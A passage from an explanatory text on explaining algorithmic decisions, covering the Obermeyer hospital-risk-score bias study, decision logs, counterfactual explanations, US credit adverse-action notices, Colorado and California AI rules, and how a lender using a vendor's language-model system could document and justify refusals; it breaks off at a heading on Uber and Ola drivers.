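A model can predict its target accurately and still do harm if somebody chose the wrong target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined commercial software that a large American hospital used to find patients with complex health needs for a programme of extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th percentile.

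The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records from 2013 to 2015. At the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The software did not use race as an input.

The software predicted the cost of care about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore rank Black patients as less needy than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from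 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained three models on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the developer found that having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%. This result came from stored data and doesn't show how many hospitals changed their software. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, asking it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show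 that the algorithm did not discriminate. Some of the researchers later published an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which advises organisations to write down both what each algorithm should predict and what it actually predicts.

Ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed this fault, because the cost predictions were good. If a patient or her doctor had been told, "This score estimates what your care will cost next year," they could have seen what was wrong with using it to measure need. The lender's target has a milder version of the same fault, because it counts people who paid late but in full as defaulters.

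### Logs of live predictions

The hospital study was possible because somebody had kept the scores. A *log* is an automatic record of a system's inputs, outputs and events, and the lender's entry for the refused applicant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and case | 14 March, 10:42, application 58213 |
| Version | Formula 3, threshold 10% |
| Inputs and sources | Income €30,000 (payslips); debt €10,000 (credit agency); 20 months at address (application form) |
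| Output | 14.2% chance of default; refusal recommended |
| Human part | Clerk 7 opened the file for four minutes and refused |
| Afterwards | Notice sent 15 March; review requested 2 April; refusal upheld 20 April |

The log has to record the version of the formula because the lender refits it from time to time, and nobody can reproduce an old score with a new formula. It also has to record the input values that the system used on the day. If the credit agency corrects her debt in May, a log that only points to the agency's current file will make the March refusal look inexplicable.

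Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Developers and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks keep them with the other records that financial law requires. Six months is too short for a lending model that predicts default within two years, because a lender that deleted its logs then could never compare its predictions with what happened. Colorado's act requires deployers to keep records showing their compliance for at least three years after each use, according to Greenberg Traurig. US credit rules generally require lenders to keep consumer applications and related records for 25 months after telling the applicant the result, yet an applicant has five years to sue for discrimination.

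The lender can then count the entries. Suppose it refuses 1,500 applications in a year, 100 of those applicants ask for a review, and staff reverse 30 of the decisions. The lender could report that it reversed 30% of the decisions it reviewed or 2% of its refusals. The two figures give very different impressions, but neither is an error rate. As in Michigan, the people who ask for a review probably have better cases than the rest, and a reviewer who only glances at the file will reverse very few decisions. The lender would learn more by re-examining a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

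Changes over time are easier to interpret. If the refusal rate for people under 25 rises from 40% to 55% in the week that a new version goes live, the new version is the first thing to check. Some of these figures could also be useful to people who were refused. The first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) suggested, as an option, that a deployer tell people the system's five most common outputs and what percentage of consumers received each.

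Logging creates privacy risks. A year of entries is a file on 10,000 people's incomes, debts and refusals, which would interest thieves and anyone who sells expensive credit to desperate people. The log also records how long each clerk spends on a case, which a manager could use to hurry them. The lender can replace names with codes, store the key separately and limit who sees the entries or the key. It can also delete the individual entries and keep only the totals once the loans have ended and the time for complaints has passed. Nobody can rescore an applicant after that, so the deletion date should depend on how long she has to challenge the decision.

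### What would have changed the result

With this log entry, the applicant would know that she scored 14.2% and needed less than 10%. She would still not know what to do about it. A counterfactual could tell her. With the lender's formula, any one of these changes would have been enough if everything else had stayed the same:

- an income of about €40,000 instead of €30,000;
- debts of about €3,400 instead of €10,000;
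- about 60 months at her address instead of 20.

She would also have got the loan with a combination of smaller changes, such as an income of €34,000 and debts of €6,000. After another year at the same address, she would only need to reduce her debts to about €5,400.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) proposed giving people statements like these. They wanted organisations to do so for automated decisions in general, including favourable ones, whether or not the law required it. They argued that a counterfactual can help someone understand a decision, contest it, or change her circumstances to get a better result. It is also short, requires no knowledge of statistics, and reveals little about a secret model.

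For complex models, they gave a method of searching for the nearest set of facts that would change the result. The computer looks for made-up facts x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where:

- x is the person's real facts;
- f(x′) is the score that the model gives the made-up facts, and y′ is the score she needs;
- d is the distance between the real and the made-up facts;
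- λ is a weight, which the computer raises until the new score is close enough to y′.

The result depends heavily on d, because somebody has to decide how many months at an address are equivalent to €1,000 of income. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested dividing each change by the input's *median absolute deviation*, which measures how far people typically are from the middle value, and adding up the results. Suppose this is €8,000 for income, €5,000 for debt and 50 months for time at an address:

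| Change | Size | Typical deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | €9,900 | €8,000 | 1.2 |
| Lower debt | €6,600 | €5,000 | 1.3 |
| Longer at address | 40 months | 50 months | 0.8 |

The nearest counterfactual is the longer stay, so the lender would in effect tell her to wait three years and four months. But if the lender had measured the deviation only among people under 25, and found 15 months instead of 50, the distance to the longer stay would be 2.7 and the method would pick income instead, even though nothing about her or the formula had changed.

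We can't decide from statistics alone which of these she should hear. Paying off debt is probably the most useful advice, since it is partly within her control and makes her a safer borrower, but €6,600 is more than a fifth of her yearly income. If she wants to contest the refusal, she may care most about time at her address, because the lender will find that factor hardest to defend. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recognised that one counterfactual may not suit everyone and recommended offering several.

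*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) describes the assumptions behind such advice. One is that a person can change one fact without affecting the others. Suppose the applicant finds a job at €40,000 in another city and moves there. On the lender's points table she now has 160 points for income, none for time at her address and minus 60 for debt. Her total is 100 and she needs 120, so the lender refuses her again even though she did what its explanation suggested.

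They also point out that the model may change while she is following the advice, and that advice about one decision can harm her elsewhere. She could clear the debt by emptying her savings and then have nothing left when her car breaks down. The lender would have to know much more about her to give better advice, so an explanation meant to respect her autonomy would give it a reason to pry. Whoever selects the counterfactual also has power over her. A lender could truthfully tell her that lower debts would help, but choose that advice because it sells a debt consolidation product.

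These criticisms are most serious when a company presents one counterfactual as *the* reason. With a points table, the lender can show her the whole calculation and let her choose what to change. With a complex model, it could give three or four counterfactuals, say what each assumes about her other facts, and promise to honour them for a stated time. The promise would have a downside for the lender, but without it the lender is asking her to spend €6,600 on a guess about what it will do.

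### American credit notices

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Lenders must send these *adverse-action notices* whether a person or a machine made the decision.

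Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender cannot just tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The reasons it gives must describe the "factors actually considered or scored", and listing more than four is unlikely to help her. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

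The commentary accepts more than one way of picking the principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender can look for the factors on which she fell furthest below the average applicant, or below the average among people who only just passed. The difference can matter a great deal. Suppose that the people who only just passed earn €33,000 on average, owe €4,000 and have been at their address for 16 months. The average applicant is the same as in the SHAP example:

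| Factor | Points below the average applicant | Points below those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 12 |
| Debt | 12 | 36 |
| Time at address | 40 | None: she has 4 more |

Under the first comparison, the lender refused her because of her income and her time at the address, and under the second, because of her debt. A lender with three inputs can list them all, but one with 200 has to choose which to list, and she will not know which comparison it used. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan criticize these notices and counterfactuals on many of the same grounds, since both show a person only a few of the factors.

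If the lender based its refusal on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to the name of the agency and a free copy of the report, which she can dispute. If the lender used a credit score, it must give her the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered hers. These disclosures deal with incorrect data much better than a list of reasons does.

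The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it held that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the closest item on its sample form. For example, "purchasing history" is too vague if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped or what she bought there.

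The circulars interpreted existing law and created no new duties. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and announced that it would issue less guidance. But the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it applies whether or not a particular circular is in force. A lender that told a court its model was too complicated to explain would still have to comply with the regulation.

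### Notices in Colorado and California

Colorado's new act extends something similar to jobs, housing, insurance and other fields. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* compares the act's approach to the Fair Credit Reporting Act's. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain her rights and tell her how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used.

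The statute doesn't expressly mention principal reasons, but it requires the attorney general to clarify the notice by rule. The draft that the Colorado Department of Law published in August 2026 was considerably more demanding than the statute:

- The deployer had to state the principal reasons specifically. "Credit score and length of employment" would do, but "internal policies" would not.
- If a reason was an inference, such as a guess about someone's social class from her address and work history, the deployer had to identify it and the data behind it.
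- If a reason was a score, the deployer had to disclose the score. In one example, a tenant had to pay a larger deposit because her predicted risk of damaging the property was 82 out of 100.
- The deployer had to disclose any fact that led to automatic refusal, and any missing information that the system would have needed.
- A deployer that could not explain how the system had influenced the decision did not comply.

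The last rule resembles the Bureau's position on complex credit models. Fisher Phillips concluded in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that employers could not use a hiring tool in Colorado if its vendor could not supply the principal reasons for each result. That would give vendors a stronger incentive to build explainable systems than any duty to write longer letters would.

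Business groups objected to much of this. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, responded to a revised draft of 6 October on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. That draft let people obtain their final scores and predictions on request and required deployers to name their data sources. Crenshaw argued that disclosing scores would help people reconstruct secret models, and that deployers should have to name only categories of sources, such as "public records". He wrote that large employers and lenders may find it impossible to trace every source behind a vendor's data.

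The point about tracing is reasonable for sources several steps removed from the deployer, but much weaker for the company that supplied the data directly. Crenshaw accepts in the fallback proposal that deployers could name that company. An applicant whose debt is recorded incorrectly needs to know which company to write to, and the phrase "consumer reporting agencies" doesn't identify one.

SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, wanted businesses to be allowed to refuse human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card refusals, when review would be commercially unreasonable and the notice clearly stated the criteria. But knowing the criteria is little help to someone they misjudge if no person will review her case.

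Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, but that they were not yet final in early December. The earlier drafts show what the department was considering, and the final wording may differ. Under the adopted text, Staney reports, deployers have 15 days to answer a request for more information and 45 days to complete a human review, in which AI "may not assist". A court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

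California's rules require more of the explanation before the decision. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business must explain in advance which categories of personal information affect the output, what kind of output the system produces, how the business uses it and what part a person plays. Afterwards, people can ask what the output was, how the system processed their information to produce it and how the business used it. They can also learn whether the business will use the output in future decisions, which the Colorado notice does not cover.

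| | US credit notice | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Normally within 30 days of a completed application | Within 30 days of an adverse decision, after a brief general notice | Before use, then on request |
| Explanation of the result | Specific principal reasons, usually no more than four | The decision and the system's role; the August draft added principal reasons | How the system processed her information, and how the business used the output |
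| Score | If the lender used a credit score | On request, under the October draft | On request |
| Data | Name of the agency that supplied a credit report | Types, categories and sources, on request | Categories that affect the output |
| Ways to challenge it | Dispute the credit report | Correct the data; human review where commercially reasonable | Opt out beforehand or appeal to a person, with exceptions |

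Neither state lets a person correct a prediction the way she can correct a fact. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado expressly excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correction. Our applicant could have her recorded debt corrected from €10,000 to €3,000, and under the August draft the lender would then have had to make the decision again. If her data are right but she thinks the 14.2% prediction is wrong, she can only seek human review.

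How much a person gains from a review depends on what the reviewer has to consider. In one of the August draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the system worked as designed, sees that her credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at any other evidence, and nobody has to consider whether the threshold was sensible.

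### Justifying the decision

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks that most explanations of AI answer the wrong question. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how somebody arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). We ask a judge for the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not for a record of which neurons fired as she decided. He argues that SHAP values and model weights belong to discovery. They help engineers find bugs, but a rejected loan applicant can do little with them, and a law that accepts them as explanations becomes a "regulatory fiction".

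Górski's comparison with expert evidence is his most persuasive point. A judge who relies on an expert has to give her own reasons for accepting the opinion, even if judges rarely reject such opinions in practice. Górski would require the same of a bank that relies on a credit score. The bank would have to set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and the argument that leads from these to the refusal.

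In support, he cites the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. He also cites official guidelines on the GDPR, which say that an organisation should explain what categories of data it uses, how it builds a profile, why the data and the profile are relevant, and how it uses the profile in the decision. Most of these items concern the system as a whole, so the justification he has in mind depends on a good system explanation.

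His evidence about readers is weaker. It comes largely from studies in which lawyers, including tax lawyers, found technical explanations foreign to the way they work. People refused loans would therefore probably struggle with such explanations too, but the studies did not test whether borrowers do better with a justification.

He is largely right when the purpose is to contest a decision. The formula shows that each month at an address adds one point but not why, so the applicant has no reasoning to dispute. If the lender explains that people who move often tend to have less stable incomes, she can reply that she moved once, to take a permanent job, and that the reason does not apply to her. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's October draft, has a similar example. An employer that tells an applicant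 it considered "employment information" has given her nothing to investigate. If it tells her that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, the way the employer applied the requirement, or the inference it drew.

An applicant who wants to correct a decision needs different information. She can't reliably find a mistake without seeing every fact the lender used and where each came from, including facts that a well-written justification would leave out as minor. She also needs the model to find out whether the mistake mattered, because an argument about prudent lending won't show that. If her debt was really €6,000, she has 104 points and the refusal stands, but if it was €3,000, she has 122 and should have got the loan.

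Górski's analogy with judges also risks allowing a lender to give a plausible justification that isn't the real reason for its decision. A court's written reasons are supposed to justify its judgment on their own, and an appeal court can overturn a judgment they do not support, whatever the judge privately thought. A lender could write an equally acceptable letter about high debts when its model had rejected an applicant because of her postcode. She might pay off the debts and still be refused a loan. If the postcode stood in for her ethnicity, the letter would also conceal her strongest ground for a complaint. Górski accepts that language models could draft justifications but, because they can make things up, suggests adding logical rules written by experts. Such rules could make a letter sound like good lending practice without ensuring that it gives the model's actual reason for the decision.

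Regulation B already requires lenders to disclose the factors actually scored, and in *Dun & Bradstreet* the Court of Justice of the European Union required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". A justification has to meet the same standard, so the lender needs the technical description that Górski would keep out of the letter. Thornhill's comment keeps both the description and the justification, but distinguishes the factors that produced the output from the institution's reasons for acting on it.

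Before the lender posts the letter, it can change all the facts given as reasons to values that the letter implies would have been acceptable, then score the applicant again. If the system still refuses her, the letter has left out something that mattered.

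## Putting an explanation together

Until now the hypothetical lender has mostly built its own model, so it has had nearly all the records it needs for an explanation. Suppose it now buys a product from a software vendor. The product includes a general-purpose language model, which the vendor rents over the internet from a third company. The language model reads each applicant's bank statements and works out her yearly income and her debts. A formula then turns these figures and her months at her address into points. The vendor fitted the formula to the lender's old loans and got the same points table as before, except that time at an address now earns at most 60 points.

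An applicant earns €36,000 from one job and €6,000 from another, owes €8,000 and has lived at her address for 20 months. She should get 168 + 20 − 48 = 140 points, and she needs 120. But the language model misclassifies the pay from her second job as transfers from a friend and leaves it out, so she gets 116 points and the lender refuses her. The formula works as the vendor described it, and the clerk sees nothing odd about the score.

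### Who holds which record

The lender has to answer her questions, whoever holds the records. (In the EU, the vendor may owe her an explanation too if it calculates the score itself.)

| Her question | Who holds the record | Where the information may stop |
|---|---|---|
| What did the language model learn from? | Model company | At the model company, apart from a public summary and some documents for the vendor |
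| How did the vendor adapt it to bank statements? | Vendor | At the vendor, which has to protect other people's statements and may claim trade secrecy |
| Which version read my statements, and with what instructions? | Vendor, if it kept a log | At the vendor, or nobody recorded it |
| What income and debts did it find? | Vendor, and the lender if it stores them | Nowhere, if the lender stores them |
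| How did these become points? | Vendor | At the vendor, if the contract keeps the formula secret |
| Which old loans did the vendor use? | Lender | Nowhere |
| Who chose the threshold, and what did the clerk do? | Lender | Nowhere |

Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes how the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. This applicant needs very little of that evidence, because she will see the mistake at once if the lender shows her that it recorded an income of €36,000. But a regulator who wants to know whether the software makes the same mistake with everyone who has two jobs needs the vendor's tests, and perhaps the model company's help.

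### Rules for passing information on

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use, so that the deployer can interpret the output and use it properly. The vendor is the developer here. Its instructions would have to cover:

- the system's purpose, its accuracy, and known circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks to people's rights;
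- any features that help explain its output, "where applicable";
- what the input data should be like, "when appropriate";
- changes that the developer planned in advance, and expected maintenance, including software updates;
- how people should oversee the system and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs.

The lender might learn from these instructions that the software is less accurate on statements from foreign banks, but would not necessarily learn the formula. The article also has no practical effect before December 2027, and it gives the applicant no right to read the instructions.

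The model company must also document its model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it, but those documents go to the vendor. Article 25 also requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the vendor needs. The lender isn't a party to that agreement and may never see it.

A lender that told a general-purpose chatbot to score its applicants, instead of using a vendor's system, would probably take on the developer's obligations. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that this happens when a deployer rebrands a system, substantially modifies it or turns it to a high-risk use. The lender would then have to write the technical documentation for a model it knows almost nothing about.

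From January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers to tell each deployer the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of its training data "to the extent known", and its known limitations. Developers must also provide instructions for use, monitoring and human review, along with anything else the deployer reasonably needs for its notices to consumers, and must tell the deployer if they withhold anything. The list doesn't expressly include error rates, and a vendor that never measured how often its system misreads foreign statements has no known limitation of that kind to report.

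The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the rules was stricter about secrets. It would have required a developer to cite its legal authority for withholding information and find a way to meet the requirement without revealing the secret. The draft also covered "midstream developers", such as our vendor, that build other companies' technology into their own products. They would have to make reasonable efforts to get the upstream developer's documentation and make it available to their customers. One example in the draft is a company that sells an application containing somebody else's language model.

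However, there may be no documentation to pass on, because the maker of a component has no duties under the act if it didn't actually know that someone had built the component into a decision system. The act also excludes technology that converses with consumers, provided nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits that use. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wants a general prohibition in the terms of service to be enough, with no duty to monitor what customers do, a rule that would be convenient for model companies.

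When the department published its draft, it also had not settled how vendors and deployers should divide the work. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the department's questions included whether vendors should have to help deployers answer consumers' requests, and who owes the explanation when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result.

If the vendor sends nothing, the act partly excuses the lender. The lender must tell an applicant the system's version and the sources of its data only to the extent that the vendor has supplied them. It must still give her a plain description of the decision and the system's role. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so the lender cannot use it to sue the vendor for the missing documents. Before it buys the system, it needs to negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to supply them.

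### Updates, lost versions and missing logs

The mistake about the second job could have started with an update. Suppose the model company replaced its language model on 3 September with one that is better overall but more cautious about irregular pay. In August the same bank statements would have earned the applicant 140 points. The points table and the information the lender gives its customers haven't changed.

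Colorado requires developers to notify deployers of a "material update", meaning one that the developer knows or should know is likely to materially affect the system's results or its intended use. The notice has to come "within a reasonable time", which could be after the update. A model company that doesn't know its model is used to read bank statements can hardly foresee how an update will affect loan applications. The vendor can check the effect by keeping 500 old sets of statements, with incomes and debts that a person has checked, and running them through each new version. If 15 of the 500 decisions change, the vendor should look at those 15 before using the new version on real applicants. To do this, it needs a rental contract that lets it stay on the old version in the meantime.

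The old version of a model may no longer exist when someone complains. Colorado requires developers to keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years, but not the model itself. So the lender could tell the applicant which version processed her statements but be unable to run it again.

That hardly matters for this applicant, because anyone can add up the pay on her statements, as long as the lender keeps them with her log entry. This check works only because there is a right answer to what she earned. If the language model had produced the score, nobody could check it that way, which is a good reason to use such models to read documents and not to score people.

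Logs often lack enough detail even for this. Piernot notes that companies commonly record an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds and any later processing. If the vendor's own program had dropped the second salary after the language model found it, someone relying on such a log would blame the wrong company.

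Explanations may also get worse while a system's accuracy stays the same. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a fraud detection model that checked 50,000 transactions a day and stayed 98.46% accurate for a year. By the end of the year, 23% of its decisions lacked an adequate explanation, as did 62% of its decisions on transactions above $10,000. This evidence is weak because Pathak invented the measure, which marks an explanation down if SHAP and LIME disagree, and 23% is below the 25% limit he set for a breach. Still, the lender could easily copy the idea by checking each month whether its staff can explain 50 recent refusals.

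### Decisions by several systems

Suppose the lender uses several AI *agents*, programs that choose their own steps towards a goal. One collects documents, another looks for fraud, a third reads the statements and searches public records, and a fourth recommends a decision. The third agent might look up one applicant's employer and pass on a report that the company is in financial trouble, but not look up the next applicant's employer. The lender can no longer publish an accurate list of the facts it uses, because they differ from person to person.

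The agents may also come from four vendors, and each can argue that its product didn't make the decision. Colorado's act helps some of them because it excludes fraud prevention and tools that only organise information for a person to review. An agent whose figures go straight into a score should not count as such a tool, but its vendor may well describe it as one.

To reconstruct a refusal, the lender needs all the agents to use the same case number. Each agent has to record what it received and from which agent, which sources it consulted, and what it passed on. The public explanation can then at least list the sources the agents are allowed to search, and the applicant can get a list of the sources they searched in her case.

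### Whether experts could check the requirements

Some of what these laws demand may be impossible to verify, even with every record. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) examined this problem for Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*, two checklists that public bodies use when they buy or run AI. Canada's directive, for example, requires departments to publish a plain-language account of how a system's components work and a description of its training data. The researchers sorted the technical criteria into seven groups and asked what experts could already check, what needed new AI techniques, and what needed other disciplines. They concluded that "we only have some of the tools".

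| Requirement | What experts could do in 2023 | What they could not yet do reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, unbiased data | Count groups, find outliers and wrong labels | Check the data behind a pre-trained model without seeing them |
| Monitoring | Flag a chosen figure when it drifts | Tell which of many changes matter |
| An account of the whole system | Build readable models for data in tables | Do the same for text, images and sound |
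| An explanation of one decision | Find the nearest counterfactual, once someone has defined "near" | Trace a large model's answer to particular training cases |
| Privacy | Publish statistics with a mathematical limit on what they reveal about anyone | Decide what privacy should mean for text |

They reviewed existing research and did not test any actual systems. They also assumed that qualified reviewers would be available, which is optimistic for most regulators. Some of the obstacles they found were not technical. No algorithm can settle what counts as a "meaningful explanation", and sometimes an explanation is the wrong remedy. Someone who distrusts a covid test that analyses her voice needs an ordinary covid test, not an account of the features the voice test used. Similarly, the applicant with two jobs needs somebody to read her bank statements.

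Some of the gaps have narrowed since 2023, but little has changed for our lender. The newer methods for tracing a language model's answers to its training texts and for reducing bias inside it require access to the model's internals, which the lender and its vendor lack. The biggest companies' public summaries of their training data are too vague to make up for that. Experts can check the points table easily, and they can test how well the rented language model reads statements, but they can't say much about why it misreads them.

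### What documentation costs

Published figures give the total cost of compliance and don't separate out the cost of explanations. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission estimated €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A Korean news report, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), gives €29,300 per system per year. Neither figure measures what companies have spent, since the duties don't apply yet.

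If our lender receives 10,000 applications a year and pays the Commission's full estimated cost in one year, the cost is between €2.40 and €4 per application. A lender with 500 applications would pay between €48 and €81 for each. This is an argument for making the vendor write most of the documentation, because the vendor can write it once and spread the cost across all its customers.

Colorado seems to have no comparable estimate. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members would bear the costs, complained in October that the department had published no quantitative analysis. He called some duties infeasible but gave no figures either. One duty he called infeasible would require a deployer that doesn't hold the relevant data about a person to list, within 15 days, every third party that does. That could be expensive for a company that buys data from dozens of brokers,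 but our lender's list would be short.

### A specimen

With the vendor's cooperation, the lender could give every applicant a page like this:

> We have used version 4 of this method to decide on loan applications since 1 October. We estimate the chance that you will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment in the first two years, and normally refuse a loan if that chance is 10% or more. Our supplier's software uses another company's language model to find your income and debts in your bank statements. We show you these figures before we use them so that you can correct any mistakes. You get 4 points for each €1,000 of yearly income and 1 point for each month at your address, up to 60, and lose 6 points for each €1,000 of debt. You need 120 points, which corresponds to the 10% limit. A member of staff makes the final decision, but follows the points in 98 cases out of 100. We use income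 and debts because they affect what you can afford to repay. We use time at your address because people in our records who had moved recently missed more payments, but we do not know why. If you moved for a good reason, such as a permanent job, you can tell us. Our supplier worked out the points from 50,000 loans made between 2016 and 2019. Only 3 in 100 went to people who had recently arrived in the country, partly because we left out loans with incomplete address histories. We do not know whether the people we refused would have repaid. When we tested the points on 10,000 past borrowers, we would have refused 1 in 9 of those who repaid, and 1 in 3 of those who repaid and were under 25. The software misread the income on 12 in 100 statements from foreign banks and 3 in 100 from other banks. You can ask for your own figures and points, correct them, or ask a different member of staff to consider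 other evidence, such as savings or a loan you repaid abroad.

The applicant with two jobs would have seen the wrong income before anyone scored her. The regulator's file would hold the evidence for each statement on the page, and much else:

| | What the regulator's file adds |
|---|---|
| Data | The datasheet, including the 4,000 discarded loans and the competitor's missing credit card balances; a description of the 20,000 statements the vendor used to adapt the language model; the model company's documentation |
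| Algorithm | The exact formula, with units and rules for missing answers; the instructions to the language model; every version and its dates; the reasons for the threshold |
| Failures | Test results by group, with numbers of people, average scores and default rates; the vendor's tests on bank statements; versions the vendor rejected; dated corrections |
| Predictions | The logs; refusal rates by month; decisions reversed on review; predicted and actual defaults |
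| Gaps | Everything the lender asked its suppliers for and did not get, with their reasons |

The last row would show a regulator which company to ask next.

### Complete or readable

The page leaves out some things that matter. The rate of 1 in 9 comes from old loans, for which staff took incomes from payslips, so it does not include mistakes in reading bank statements. The vendor tested the language model and the formula separately, and nobody tested them together. The lender could run the whole system on recent applications from people who got loans, check the incomes by hand, and count how many decisions the reading mistakes changed. The page could then give a figure for the whole system. That would be better than adding a sentence about the gap in testing, which most readers would not know how to use.

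Most omissions have no such fix, so the lender needs a rule for deciding which ones to mention on the page. A sensible rule is to include a fact if it could change what a reader does. The missing credit card balances make the points slightly wrong for nearly everybody, but an applicant can't do anything about them, so that omission belongs in the file. The shortage of newcomers' loans belongs on the page, because a newcomer who reads about it may send proof that she repaid a loan abroad. The higher error rate for under-25s, which the lender would probably like to leave out, belongs there for the same reason.

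*Layered disclosure*, which gives different readers different amounts of detail, removes part of the conflict. Colorado's notices already give more detail after a bad result and more again on request. The lender could add a layer for advisers and consumer groups by giving them the regulator's file without the personal data and genuine trade secrets. A debt adviser who sees forty refused clients a year might notice that the software keeps missing second jobs, a pattern no single applicant could see.

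Layers also let the lender hide embarrassing facts. A company could put the 35% rate for young people 60 pages into the file and truthfully say it had disclosed the rate. Someone who has read the whole file therefore has to check the page against it, and for most lenders only the regulator or an independent auditor can do that.

The layers can also stop matching if the vendor updates the software and no one rewrites the page. The lender should put the same version number on the page, in the file and in each applicant's log entry. If an applicant's refusal came from version 5 but the page describes version 4, she can see that she has the wrong explanation.

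## Whether explanations are given and whether they help

A lender that gave every applicant the specimen page would do more than most organisations seem to do now. The evidence about current practice is patchy. Much of it comes from people who asked for an explanation and complained about the answer, so it probably makes organisations look worse than they are.

### What people get when they ask

Researchers can avoid this bias by arranging the requests themselves. For *Explaining automated decision-making: a multinational study* (2022), Dexe, Franke and colleagues recruited insurance customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to ask 26 companies how they set premiums. This question was about the system. The replies had omissions and other shortcomings. The researchers also noticed that translations of the GDPR differ enough for companies to interpret their duty differently,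 a problem the Court of Justice addressed only in 2025. Some insurers may not have been required to answer, if a person took part in setting the price. The 14 French test requests described earlier had worse results, with only one organisation supplying any of the information.

Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, studied disputes that had reached courts and data protection authorities across the EU. The disputes concerned which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain, and how to balance the right against other interests. They argue that Article 86 of the AI Act leaves many of these questions open, so a company that wants to resist a request under the new act can reuse arguments from the old cases.

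Case law cannot show how often organisations comply, because people who got a good explanation have no reason to sue and people who don't know their rights are unlikely to. The second group may be large. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could have a person step in when a decision about them is automated, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

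People who do go to court can wait a long time. CK, the customer who was denied a €10 phone contract, won her first judgment in October 2019 and more than five years later was still litigating what it required. But *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) mentions an Austrian ruling of May 2025 that gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

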